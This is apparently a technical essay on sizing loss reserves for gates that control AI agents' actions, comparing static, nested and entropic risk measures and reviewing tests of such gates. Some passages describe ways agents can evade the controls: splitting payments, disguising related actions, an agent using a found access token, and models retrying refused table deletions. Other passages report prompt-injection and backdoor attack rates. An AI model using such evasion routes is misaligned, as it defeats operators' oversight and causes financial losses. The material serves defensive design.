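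The probability that these losses exceed $306.3 is about 10⁻⁹⁴, so an operator who only wants to cover the week's losses would waste most of the nested reserve. But the static figures are this low only because the losses are independent. If every pair of losses had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be $33 instead of $10, and the $116.4 reserve would fall short in 31% of weeks. If all 100 losses were always equal, static CVaR would also be $306.3. An agent's mistakes often share a cause, so its risk probably lies between that of independent losses and that of equal losses.

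### Paying for the error budget once

The entropic risk measure offers a reserve that is nearly as small as the static ones and still responds to news. Let ℓ_s be the loss from action s and H_s the history before it. The gate charges each action its one-step entropic risk:

r_s = (1/γ) log E[exp(γℓ_s) | H_s]

It also sets aside a margin of ln(1/α)/γ once, at the start of the run. To see what this guarantees, define the score

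M_t = exp(γ[(ℓ₁ − r₁) + … + (ℓ_t − r_t)])

The definition of r_t makes the expected value of exp(γ(ℓ_t − r_t)), given the history, exactly 1. So M_t starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the following holds after every action t:

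ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_t < r₁ + … + r_t + ln(1/α)/γ

For the normal losses, each charge is 1 + γ/2, so the total reserve is 100 + 50γ + ln(20)/γ. This is smallest when γ is about 0.245 per dollar. The charge is then $1.12 per action and the margin is $12.2. The total is $124.5, which is $8 more than the static quantile and less than a third of the separate reserves.

This connects alpha-spending with time-consistent risk measures. The operator uses all of α once, in setting the margin, and so needs no schedule for dividing it among the actions. But the guarantee then covers only the running total, and the loss from a single action exceeds its $1.12 charge 45% of the time.

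Unlike the static quantile, the bound doesn't require independent losses. It also holds if the agent chooses each action in response to the last one, because every charge takes the history into account. The operator can also check the bound during the run. After 50 actions, the charges and the margin add up to $68.4. If the agent has lost $75 by then, either an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred or the charges are too low. With a static reserve of $116.4, the operator would see $41 left and might not notice anything wrong.

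The operator has to fix γ before the run, but a poor guess about the run's length raises the reserve only slightly. If the operator expects 100 actions and the run lasts 400, γ = 0.245 gives a reserve of $461, compared with $449 for the best γ.

The gate doesn't need to know the whole distribution of the losses. If a loss is always between 0 and b, and its expected value given the history is at most m, then

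E[exp(γℓ)] ≤ 1 + (m/b)(exp(γb) − 1)

because the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. For the refunds, b is $295 and m is 2% of that, or $5.90. With γ = 0.004 per dollar, each refund costs at most $11.03 and the margin is $749.

| Reserve for 100 refunds | Amount |
|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the total | $1,475 |
| 95% CVaR of the total | $1,597 |
| Entropic charges plus margin | $1,851 |
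| Nested 95% CVaR | $11,800 |
| Separate reserves, α_s = 0.0005 | $29,500 |
| Worst-case sum | $29,500 |

The gate has to reserve every refund in full because a 2% chance of fraud is far above 0.05%, so the separate reserves are no smaller than the worst-case sum.

### Where the entropic reserve fails

The bound is only as good as the limits b and m. If 4% of refunds are fraudulent and the operator assumed 2%, losses exceed the $1,851 reserve in 11% of weeks. (They exceed the static quantile in 21%.)

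Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000. Its expected loss is $5, but with γ = 0.004 its charge is about $47,700. A smaller γ would reduce that charge but raise the margin for everything else. For uncapped Pareto losses, the charge is infinite for any γ above zero. An action that risks a rare disaster needs its own reserve, a cap on its loss, or the safe default.

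To limit the running total of extra losses with the bound above, the gate must also charge the entropic risk of each action's extra loss, which is the total loss with the action minus the total loss with the safe default. Chen instead defines an action's price as the entropic risk of the first total minus the entropic risk of the second. The two quantities are equal if the default's loss is a known amount, such as $5 for a draft, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose the action and the default each have a 10% chance of losing $100, independently of each other. Chen's price is then zero because the two risks are equal, but there is a 9% chance that the action loses $100 when the default would have lost nothing.

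### How closely nested CVaR can follow static CVaR

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, compare static and nested measures in general and note that static measures are by far the more common in financial practice. Under the banking rules they describe, a bank calculated the ten-day loss it had a 1% chance of exceeding and held at least three times that amount, to allow for losses beyond that level and for errors in the model. Managers told them that nested measures seemed too conservative, because such measures take extremes of values that are already extreme.

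The managers were only partly right, because nested CVaR is sometimes lower than static CVaR, as the previous section showed. If some outcomes are gains, either can fall below the other by any amount. Iancu and colleagues give one plan whose static value stays at 1 while its nested value falls without limit as the gains grow, and another where the static value falls instead.

For losses that are never negative, there is a limit on how far the nested value can exceed the static one. Let κ be the worst fraction for static CVaR and κ_t the worst fraction at step t of the nested version. The nested value is then at most

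κ/(κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κ_T)

times the static value, or no greater than the static value if this ratio is below 1. In the parcel example from the previous section, every fraction was one half and there were two steps, so the limit is a factor of 2. Plan Y had a static value of 6 and a nested value of 11, a factor of 1.83. With a fraction of 5% at each of 100 steps, the limit is 20⁹⁹, which is no practical help.

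The formula also shows how to choose the one-step fractions so that the nested value never exceeds the static one. For 100 steps and κ = 5%, each fraction must be at least 97%. With the normal losses, this gives a nested value of $106.9, well below the static CVaR of $120.6. A fraction of about 89% would make the two equal. But a measure that averages the worst 89% of outcomes is barely affected by rare disasters, and would value the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 at $5.60.

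An operator might instead want a nested measure that is never lower than static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues identify the smallest coherent measure that qualifies. It uses the worst case in every state that had a probability of 1 − κ or less at the start. For κ = 5%, the threshold is 95%, and most runs quickly reach such a state. Three honest refunds in a row have a probability of 94.1%, so from the fourth refund on, the measure treats every remaining refund as fraudulent. The reserve for all 100 refunds is about $29,260, almost the worst-case sum.

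The entropic reserve isn't coherent, so this result doesn't apply to it, even though the reserve is never lower than static CVaR. Static CVaR at 5% is the highest expected loss under any probability model that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the operator's model does. Such a model has a relative entropy of at most ln(20) relative to the operator's model. As the previous section explained, the entropic risk is the highest expected loss after subtracting a penalty equal to the relative entropy divided by γ. For these models the penalty is at most ln(20)/γ, and the reserve's margin adds ln(20)/γ back.

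### Pension reserves

Actuaries have tried nested reserves on pension funds, which also have to cover a long series of uncertain results. In *Iterated VaR or CTE measures*, Devolder and Lebègue (2017) study a fund that guarantees its members a fixed return. They nest quantiles (value at risk, or VaR) and CVaR (which actuaries also call conditional tail expectation, or CTE). They conclude that the required capital can be expensive and that the safety level needs careful attention.

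Devolder and Lebègue (2016), in *Compositions of Conditional Risk Measures and Solvency Capital*, show that a time-consistent measure can be expensive. If the fund uses the same strict safety level every year, such as a 99.5% quantile, the capital it needs rises with the length of the guarantee towards 100% of the initial portfolio. That is enough to pay the whole guarantee even if the investments become worthless. Revaluing more often makes this worse, because a 45-year pension has 45 yearly steps but about 2,340 weekly ones.

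The same applies to a gate that revalues after every tool call. Suppose each of the 100 normal losses is the sum of four smaller independent losses, one for each tool call in the action. The total loss keeps the same distribution, but the nested margin doubles from $206 to $413.

To reduce the capital, Devolder and Lebègue apply the full safety level only to the last year and relax it for the years before. In one version, the level falls steadily from 99.5% to 50% as the time left increases. The measure remains time-consistent, and the capital eventually falls for long guarantees instead of rising. But they acknowledge that varying the levels can produce almost any pattern of capital, so it is hard to say which choice is reasonable. Relaxing the early steps may suit a pension, which pays out at the end, but it would be dangerous for an agent that can delete a database in its first minute.

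### What it costs to change the plan

The argument for time consistency is that reversals do harm. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, measure this harm for an investor who starts with $1. In each of two periods, the investor can hold cash or a risky asset that is equally likely to double or halve. The objective gives equal weight to the expected final wealth and to its average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Because there are four equally likely outcomes, that average is the lowest final wealth.

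The best plan is to put 50 cents in the risky asset. If it doubles, the investor has $1.50 and bets it all again. If it halves, the investor has $0.75 and switches to cash. At the start, the second bet doesn't lower the plan's worst outcome, because losing it also leaves $0.75. But once the asset has doubled, the branch where it halved first is no longer possible. Betting could now leave $0.75, while cash guarantees $1.50, so the investor recalculates and keeps the cash.

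| Policy | Possible final wealth | Objective at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, carried out | 3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.031 |
| What the investor actually does | 1.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Nested measure: cash throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.000 |

The investor gets 9.09% less than planned, which is worse under the original objective than not investing at all. Under the nested measure, the investor chooses cash from the start and carries out that plan, although it gives up 3% compared with the best plan.

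Rudloff and colleagues repeated the calculation with up to ten periods and different weights on the worst outcomes. The gap between plan and result was zero when the investor cared only about the expected value or only about the worst outcomes. Between these extremes, it reached 67.58% with ten periods and 80% of the weight on the worst outcomes, but it never exceeded 0.12% when that weight was 10%. These figures suggest that a gate can recalculate a mostly risk-neutral objective without much harm, but they come from one artificial asset and don't predict how much an agent's gate would lose.

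Time consistency can also do more harm than good. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two decisions. Each time, the agent can lose 5 for certain or take a gamble that gains 100 with 90% probability and loses 10 otherwise. The measure is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Judged one at a time, each gamble is worth −10, so the agent chooses the certain loss twice and loses 10 in total. Gambling twice would have gained at least 90 with 99% probability, and the worst 10% of totals would have averaged a gain of 79. (The paper prints 7.9, the figure before dividing by the 10%.) Nested CVaR values the two gambles at −20, a total that has only a 1% probability.

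A static measure works best in a case like this, where the decisions are independent, their results are additive, and the gate follows its plan.

### Explaining and checking the reserve

An operator can explain a static quantile to a customer or a regulator in one sentence: "Losses will exceed this amount in one week out of 20." An auditor can check the claim. If it is right, the reserve should fall short in two or three weeks over a year, and the probability of seven or more shortfalls is about 1.5%.

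No such sentence describes the nested figure of $306.3. In the normal example, losses would never reach it in practice, so a clean record wouldn't show whether the operator had calculated it correctly. An auditor could test the one-step forecasts instead, since 100 actions a week provide 5,200 of them in a year. Rudloff and colleagues interpret the nested value using certainty equivalents. At the last step, the value is the fixed sum the decision-maker would accept in place of the uncertain result. One step earlier, it is the fixed sum they would accept in place of that uncertain value, and so on back to the start. This interpretation is precise but would be difficult to put in a contract.

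Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, also consider static measures easier to interpret, but argue that neither type suits an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A static measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date, and one with no end date would need unlimited memory. They object that the time consistency of nested measures stops later observations from changing how risky one outcome looks compared with another. This is overstated, because a time-consistent measure can still change its ranking in some states. In the parcel example, expected loss does so if the parcel turns out to have been delivered. Their case is stronger when the agent meets situations that its forecasts left out, because the nested value omits them too.

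### News in the middle of the week

Suppose the agent with the normal losses has taken 50 of its 100 actions by Wednesday and lost $50, exactly as expected. The static reserve of $116.4 has $66.4 left.

The operator now learns that fraudsters have copied the company's receipts. The loss from each of the 50 remaining actions has a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $2. Their total loss has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $14, so the static reserve has about a 99% chance of falling short.

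A gate using the entropic reserve started the week with $112.2 for charges and has spent $56.1. Each action now costs $2.49, so the gate executes 22 more and sends the other 28 to their safe defaults. The original guarantee still holds, so the total stays below $124.5 with at least 95% probability.

The static reserve would have had this weakness even if the operator had foreseen the risk. If bad news of this kind arrives in 4% of weeks, including it in the forecast raises the 95% quantile from $116.4 to $122.5. A reserve of that size covers losses in 95% of all weeks but falls short in 96% of the weeks with bad news. A hard stop when losses reach the reserve would help if the operator saw every loss immediately, but operators often discover fraud weeks later, after the agent has finished all 100 actions.

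Suppose instead that the courier starts photographing every delivery, and the loss from each remaining action falls to a mean of $0.20 with a standard deviation of $0.20. A reserve of $12.3 would cover the other 50 actions with 95% probability, so $54 of the static reserve sits idle for the rest of the week. The entropic charge falls to about $0.20 per action, and the $56.1 left for charges would cover 273 more actions instead of 50. The gate could use the surplus for work that people would otherwise have to review.

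Much of the benefit in both cases comes from updating the forecast. An operator could also recalculate the static quantile on Wednesday, which would give $173 after the bad news and $62 after the good. But each recalculation comes with a new guarantee that has its own 5% chance of failure, whereas the entropic reserve covers every update with the same α. If nobody will learn anything during the run, or nobody could act on it, updating has no value and a static reserve takes less effort.

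## A gate that uses both budgets, and its test results

The Actuarial Action Interface, the gate whose seven action classes appeared at the start, reserves money for each action from the loss budget B. It sets the amounts so that the chance of any shortfall stays within the error budget α.

### Quote, bind and commit

The agent has no credentials for the database or the payment system and can only send proposals to the gate. Chen divides the gate's work into three stages.

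At the quote stage, the gate translates the proposal into a standard form, checks that the action is possible, looks up the safe default and calculates a reserve:

reserve = estimated toll + calibration term

The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of its safe default, and the calibration term allows for error in the estimate. A quote changes nothing outside the gate and uses none of the budget.

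At the bind stage, the gate compares the reserve with what remains of B. If the reserve fits, the gate deducts it and issues a token that permits this one action. If not, the gate uses the safe default or escalates. It checks and deducts in a single operation, so two agents that share a budget can't both use the same part of it.

At the commit stage, the program that runs the tools compares the token with the current state of the data. If a colleague has refunded the customer since the quote, the token no longer matches, and the gate has to quote again or use the safe default.

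Suppose B is $1,000 and each $300 refund needs a reserve of $295. The gate executes three refunds, which leaves $115, and turns the fourth into a draft. It can still execute a row update with a reserve of $80. Each refund uses the full $295 of the budget, even if the claim turns out to be genuine. Chen's gate records the unused part of the reserve but does not return it to the budget.

When a proposal doesn't correspond to one definite action, the gate lists up to five actions that the agent may have meant and records the highest of their reserves. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why such failures shouldn't count as safe behaviour. In one set of runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 had a failure rate of about 36%. If a gate replaced each unclear proposal with a safe default and recorded no reserve, this model would look safer than one whose proposals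 were clear enough to be assigned reserves.

The tokens protect a tool only if the agent has no other way to reach it. The agent at PocketOS found a working access token on the user's machine, and Chen says the gate does not defend against compromised credentials.

### Tolls and losses

For an action a with safe default a⁰, Chen's *Foundations* defines the toll as

toll = ρ(L(a)) − ρ(L(a⁰))

Here ρ is a time-consistent risk measure, normally the entropic one, and L is the total loss by the end of the run. An action's toll depends on the default, the risk measure, the model of the environment, the policy the agent follows afterwards and the group of actions that share a budget, so Chen doesn't claim that an action has one correct toll.

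The toll can differ from the extra loss, as the previous section showed, and it also depends on what the operator counts as a loss. The $300 refund from earlier has a $5 draft as its default and a 2% chance of fraud, and γ is 0.004 per dollar. If the operator counts every refund as a loss, executing the refund always loses $300, while the draft loses $5 if the claim is fraudulent and $305 if it is genuine. The risk is then $300 for executing and $301.48 for drafting, so the toll is negative and the gate treats it as zero. If the operator counts only wrongful payments, the refund loses $300 with 2% probability, the draft always loses $5, and the toll is $6.34. The extra loss is the same either way, at $295 for a fraudulent claim and −$5 for a genuine one.

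Chen proves one theorem about tolls and another about losses:

| | Budget theorem | Coverage theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | With probability at least 1 − δ, no action's toll exceeds its reserve | Given the history before action s, its extra loss stays within its reserve with probability at least 1 − α_s, and the α_s add up to at most α |
| Conclusion | With probability at least 1 − δ, the tolls of all executed actions total at most B | With probability at least 1 − α, the running total of extra losses never exceeds the running total of reserves |

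The budget theorem is proved by adding up the reserves the gate deducts. They total at most B, so if every toll is within its reserve, the tolls also total at most B. The same reasoning completes the proof of the coverage theorem, because losses that stay within the reserves also total at most B.

In the refund example, the two theorems require very different reserves. If the operator counts every refund as a loss, the toll is zero. The gate could reserve nothing, execute 100 refunds and still satisfy the budget theorem, even though about two of them would be fraudulent and cost an extra $295 each. At α_s = 0.0005, the coverage theorem requires a reserve of $295 for every refund, all of which has to come from the calibration term.

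Neither proof uses time consistency. The coverage theorem follows from the union bound alone. It would still hold if the gate replaced the estimated toll with the expected loss, static CVaR or a random number, provided the calibration term made the reserves large enough. A time-consistent measure prevents the gate from reversing its rankings of plans, but whether the reserves are adequate depends on calibration, which is difficult when the agent reacts to the gate.

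### The same price whole or in parts

To keep an agent from saving budget by splitting a refund, Chen's *Foundations* prices the total exposure. Let E be the exposure that has built up so far in a group of related actions, such as all refunds to one customer within a month. An action that adds e to it costs

Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)

where Φ is a fixed function that never decreases. When the gate adds up these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total depends only on the exposure at the start and at the end.

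In one of Chen's tests, Φ(E) is 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below $50. A single $300 refund then costs $375. Three refunds of $100 cost $75, $150 and $150, which also add up to $375.

The gate can treat the single refund and the three smaller ones differently even though both options would use the same amount of the budget. If only $200 remains, the gate refuses the single refund but can allow the first of the smaller ones. Chen therefore has the gate calculate how much of the budget a whole group of related payments would use before it executes any of them.

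The identity requires a shared ledger that records every part before the gate prices the next one. It also assumes that earlier actions affect the risk only through the total exposure. Evasion generally means making related actions look unrelated, or making an action look like a less serious one. Chen's stress tests found an example of each that an early version of the gate underpriced, and a revised version fixed both. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts* extends the result to several accounts with one owner, if the contract adds up their exposure and the owner can't hide the connection.

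A simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows why the ledger has to cover all the agents. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated at most $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy. Gates that checked each order separately approved every one, and exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. A shared ledger kept exposure within the limit in every run.

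Mohammadi and Bindschaedler classify Chen's gate as one that checks a single run. Chen's design allows several agents to share a ledger, but in the database test each run had its own ledger.

The shared ledger guarantees only that the declared charges stay within the budget. In another simulation, the alert also reduced the average share of each order's value that the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. Exposure then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the ledger still showed it within budget. Similarly, the reserves in Chen's coverage theorem would no longer cover the losses with the stated probability.

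### Refunds and databases

Chen tested the gate in a simulation of five customer service cases, including a routine return, a suspected fraud and a request to delete an account. Chen compared the average loss with the authority the gate released, which is the share of proposed actions it executed, with more weight given to more powerful classes of action and larger amounts.

| Rule | Authority released | Average loss |
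|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.00 | $302 |
| Flat cap | 0.747 | $287 |
| Gate, budget 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Gate, budget 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
| Gate, budget 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Gate, budget 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Gate, budget 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the gate released slightly more authority than the flat cap, with about half the loss. This is the best evidence in Chen's paper for setting a separate charge for each action. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, charges based on action type similarly let agents execute 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value did, at the same level of safety.

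The advantage depends on the budget. The largest total reserve any case needs is 1,000, so a gate with that budget refuses nothing and gives the same loss as no gate. Chen also penalised wrongly refusing a legitimate request, so that blocking everything would not automatically score best. Even so, the smallest budget gave the lowest loss, and with it the gate refused most of the authority the agent asked for. An operator therefore can't choose the budget B by minimising this loss alone, and must also put a value on the work the agent gets done.

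The database test used 360 recorded runs, 30 for each combination of three models and four tasks. Chen replayed the same proposals with different budgets, which removed the models' randomness from the comparison but meant that the agents could not react to a refusal.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,500 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153.3 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $226.7 | 0% |
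| 6,500 | $946.7 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $947.5 | 53.3% |

With no gate, the average loss across the three models was about $1,075. Up to a budget of 5,500, the gate prevented all of this loss by refusing every action that needed a reserve. Between 6,250 and 6,500, the budget became large enough to allow deleting a table, and the average loss more than quadrupled. The gate still kept its guarantee at 6,500, since an operator who sets that budget has accepted losses of up to that amount. But raising the budget tends to allow whole classes of action at once, rather than loosening the gate gradually.

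Chen found the same pattern in published logs of airline customer service agents. Raising the budget from 500 to 750 brought bookings within budget and multiplied the estimated loss by 14. The budget needed to release half of the authority ranged from 289 in the refund simulation to 6,457 for the databases, so an operator can't copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

### Live models and missing comparisons

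In the live test, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 worked on a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and deleting it counted as a loss of $1,350. The other was to clear out old rows, where a mistake cost $700. Each model attempted each task five times with a budget of 500, and all 30 runs avoided the loss. (One of the 30 also had a technical failure in the connection to the model, and Chen kept it in the results.)

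The gate avoided these losses by refusing the actions that would have caused them. Deleting the table needed a reserve of about 6,359, so a budget of 500 could never have allowed it. A rule banning changes to existing data would have prevented the same losses. The live models kept trying after a refusal, making between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals of this kind on average, and the gate still enforced its budget. The tests don't show that the gate could distinguish harmful deletions from useful ones.

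With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed deleting it in the other three, so its average loss was $540.

The $6,359 reserve is 4.7 times the $1,350 loss it was meant to cover. If the deletion could not have cost more than $1,350, reserving that amount would have been enough and would have left more of the budget free.

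Several of the gate's main features remain untested. Chen used only equal shares of α in the main experiments. No experiment replaced the time-consistent risk measure with an alternative such as static CVaR, so we can't tell from the results whether time consistency helped. Chen reports average losses but not how often a loss exceeded its reserve, and has yet to check on held-out data that the reserves meet their stated levels, as the coverage theorem assumes.

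### A tail-risk check without a guarantee

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, offer a different way to check risk against a shared budget. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

1. It samples 200 possible outputs for the action the agent has chosen.
2. A set of rules and a language model give each output a cost in points. Sending data outside the company scores higher than reading a file, for example.
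3. TAS averages the worst 5% of the costs, with more weight on the worst of them. Such a weighted average is called a spectral risk measure.
4. If the average is within the remaining budget, which starts at 20 points, the agent proceeds. Otherwise TAS has it choose another action, and after repeated failures it ends the run with a fixed safe response.

The weights increase by only about 5% between the mildest and the most severe of these outcomes, so the measure is almost the same as ordinary CVaR.

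Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools. The figures are average attack success rates for agents built on Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in data the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
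| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When nobody attacked, the agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with TAS and 61.8% without it. (The paper's text gives larger relative improvements for the first two attacks than these averages imply.) On AgentDojo, TAS cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, while task completion rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. For GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 6.8% to 1.4% and task completion hardly changed. TAS needs 2.3 times as much computation as an agent with no defence, mostly because of the sampling.

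These are substantial reductions, but a system that still lets through 30% to 45% of some attacks is not enough protection for irreversible actions. It is also unclear how often TAS blocks harmless work. Pan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. That rate therefore includes failures that had nothing to do with TAS, and in the same table an agent with no defence has a rate of 43.3%.

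Pan and colleagues prove no guarantee for TAS, but a weak one follows if the samples and scores are accurate. The average of the worst 5% of costs is at least as high as the 95% quantile, so a step that passes the check has at most a 5% chance of costing more than the remaining budget. But TAS applies the same 5% at every step, without an error budget for the whole run. Over ten steps, the union bound only limits the chance of at least one such overrun to 50%. TAS also considers only the cost of the next step, so it can approve a low-cost action that makes a high-cost one unavoidable.

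One of the paper's experiments comes close to the comparison of risk measures that Chen's tests lack. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail average with an ordinary average, the success rate for malicious prompts rose from 45.2% to 78.9%. But an ordinary average is never higher than the average of the worst 5%, so the same budget of 20 became a looser limit. A fairer test would have lowered the budget until both versions completed the same share of tasks. In another experiment, removing the extra weight on the worst outcomes raised the rate to 62.5%. Weights that differ by only 5% can hardly explain such a large change, so this experiment may have changed something else.

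After each step, TAS deducts the step's scored cost from the budget, while Chen's gate deducts the whole reserve. In effect, TAS returns the unused part of the reserve immediately.

### When an unused reserve can return

A gate that never returns anything eventually uses up its loss budget even if every action turns out well. To see when a return is safe, call an action settled once its extra loss is known and can no longer change. The gate can then calculate the remaining budget as

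B − losses of settled actions − reserves of unsettled actions

where a negative loss counts as zero, and execute a new action only if its reserve fits into that amount.

This rule still keeps the total loss within B, as long as no action's loss exceeds its reserve. A new action can't push the remaining budget below zero, because the gate checks first. When an action settles, its loss replaces a reserve that was at least as large, so the remaining budget doesn't fall. Once every action has settled, only losses remain in the calculation, and they total at most B. By the coverage theorem, all losses stay within their reserves with probability at least 1 − α.

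In the earlier example, the gate had executed three refunds from a $1,000 budget and had $115 left. If two of the claims turn out to be genuine, $590 returns to the budget, and the gate can execute two more refunds. Each new action still needs its own share of α, because a harmless outcome returns almost none of the error probability already spent.

The argument requires each reserve to cover its own action. It doesn't apply to the entropic charges in the previous section, because there the unused charges from some actions offset the losses from others.

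Returning a reserve too early breaks the guarantee. Suppose B is $1,475, enough for five refunds, and the gate returns each $295 after an hour if nobody has reported a problem. Fraud is usually discovered three weeks later, so the gate can execute all 100 of the week's refunds. If 10% of the claims are fraudulent, the losses exceed $1,475 in about 94% of weeks, even though every reserve was large enough for its own refund. At the end of the week, the ledger still shows the full $1,475 as available. If the gate had held the reserves, it would have stopped after five refunds.

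Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured the effect of delay on a related control, a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit with immediate reports, but reached 2.2 times when reports arrived 50 time steps late. Their own ledger is meant to return a charge when an agent cancels or reverses an action, using settlement receipts as evidence, but they did not test these returns.

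How long an action takes to settle depends on what it does. *Atomix* (2026), which separates running a tool from making its effects permanent, gives the example of a travel booking. The agent can release a flight hold for a full refund and cancel a hotel reservation for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email. A gate could return the whole reserve for the flight once the agent releases the hold, and the reserve for the hotel, minus the fee, once the agent cancels. It has to wait for these steps because the agent might not take them in time. It has to keep the reserve for the email until the operator can rule out further harm.

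The gate can return an action's reserve as soon as it confirms that the action never ran. But when a payment request times out, the money may already have left the account. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore keeps uncertain effects charged to the budget while the system recovers from a failure.

Some losses have no settlement date. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) attaches collateral to each approved action to pay for harm that remains afterwards, but it excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation. A gate also has no obvious point at which to return the reserves for such actions.

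Starting a new budget every week can have the same effect as returning reserves too early. If last week's refunds are still unsettled, their reserves have to carry over into the new week. Otherwise the operator could have several weeks of hidden losses outstanding at once, even though each week's losses are within that week's budget.

Returning reserves, even slowly, can greatly reduce the money needed for a long run. If reserves were never returned, 5,200 refunds a year would need about $1.53 million. If each refund settles after three weeks, about 300 are unsettled at any time, and they need $88,500 in reserves. At a fraud rate of 2%, the operator would also need about $31,000 for the year's confirmed losses, plus a margin in case fraud is more common than expected.
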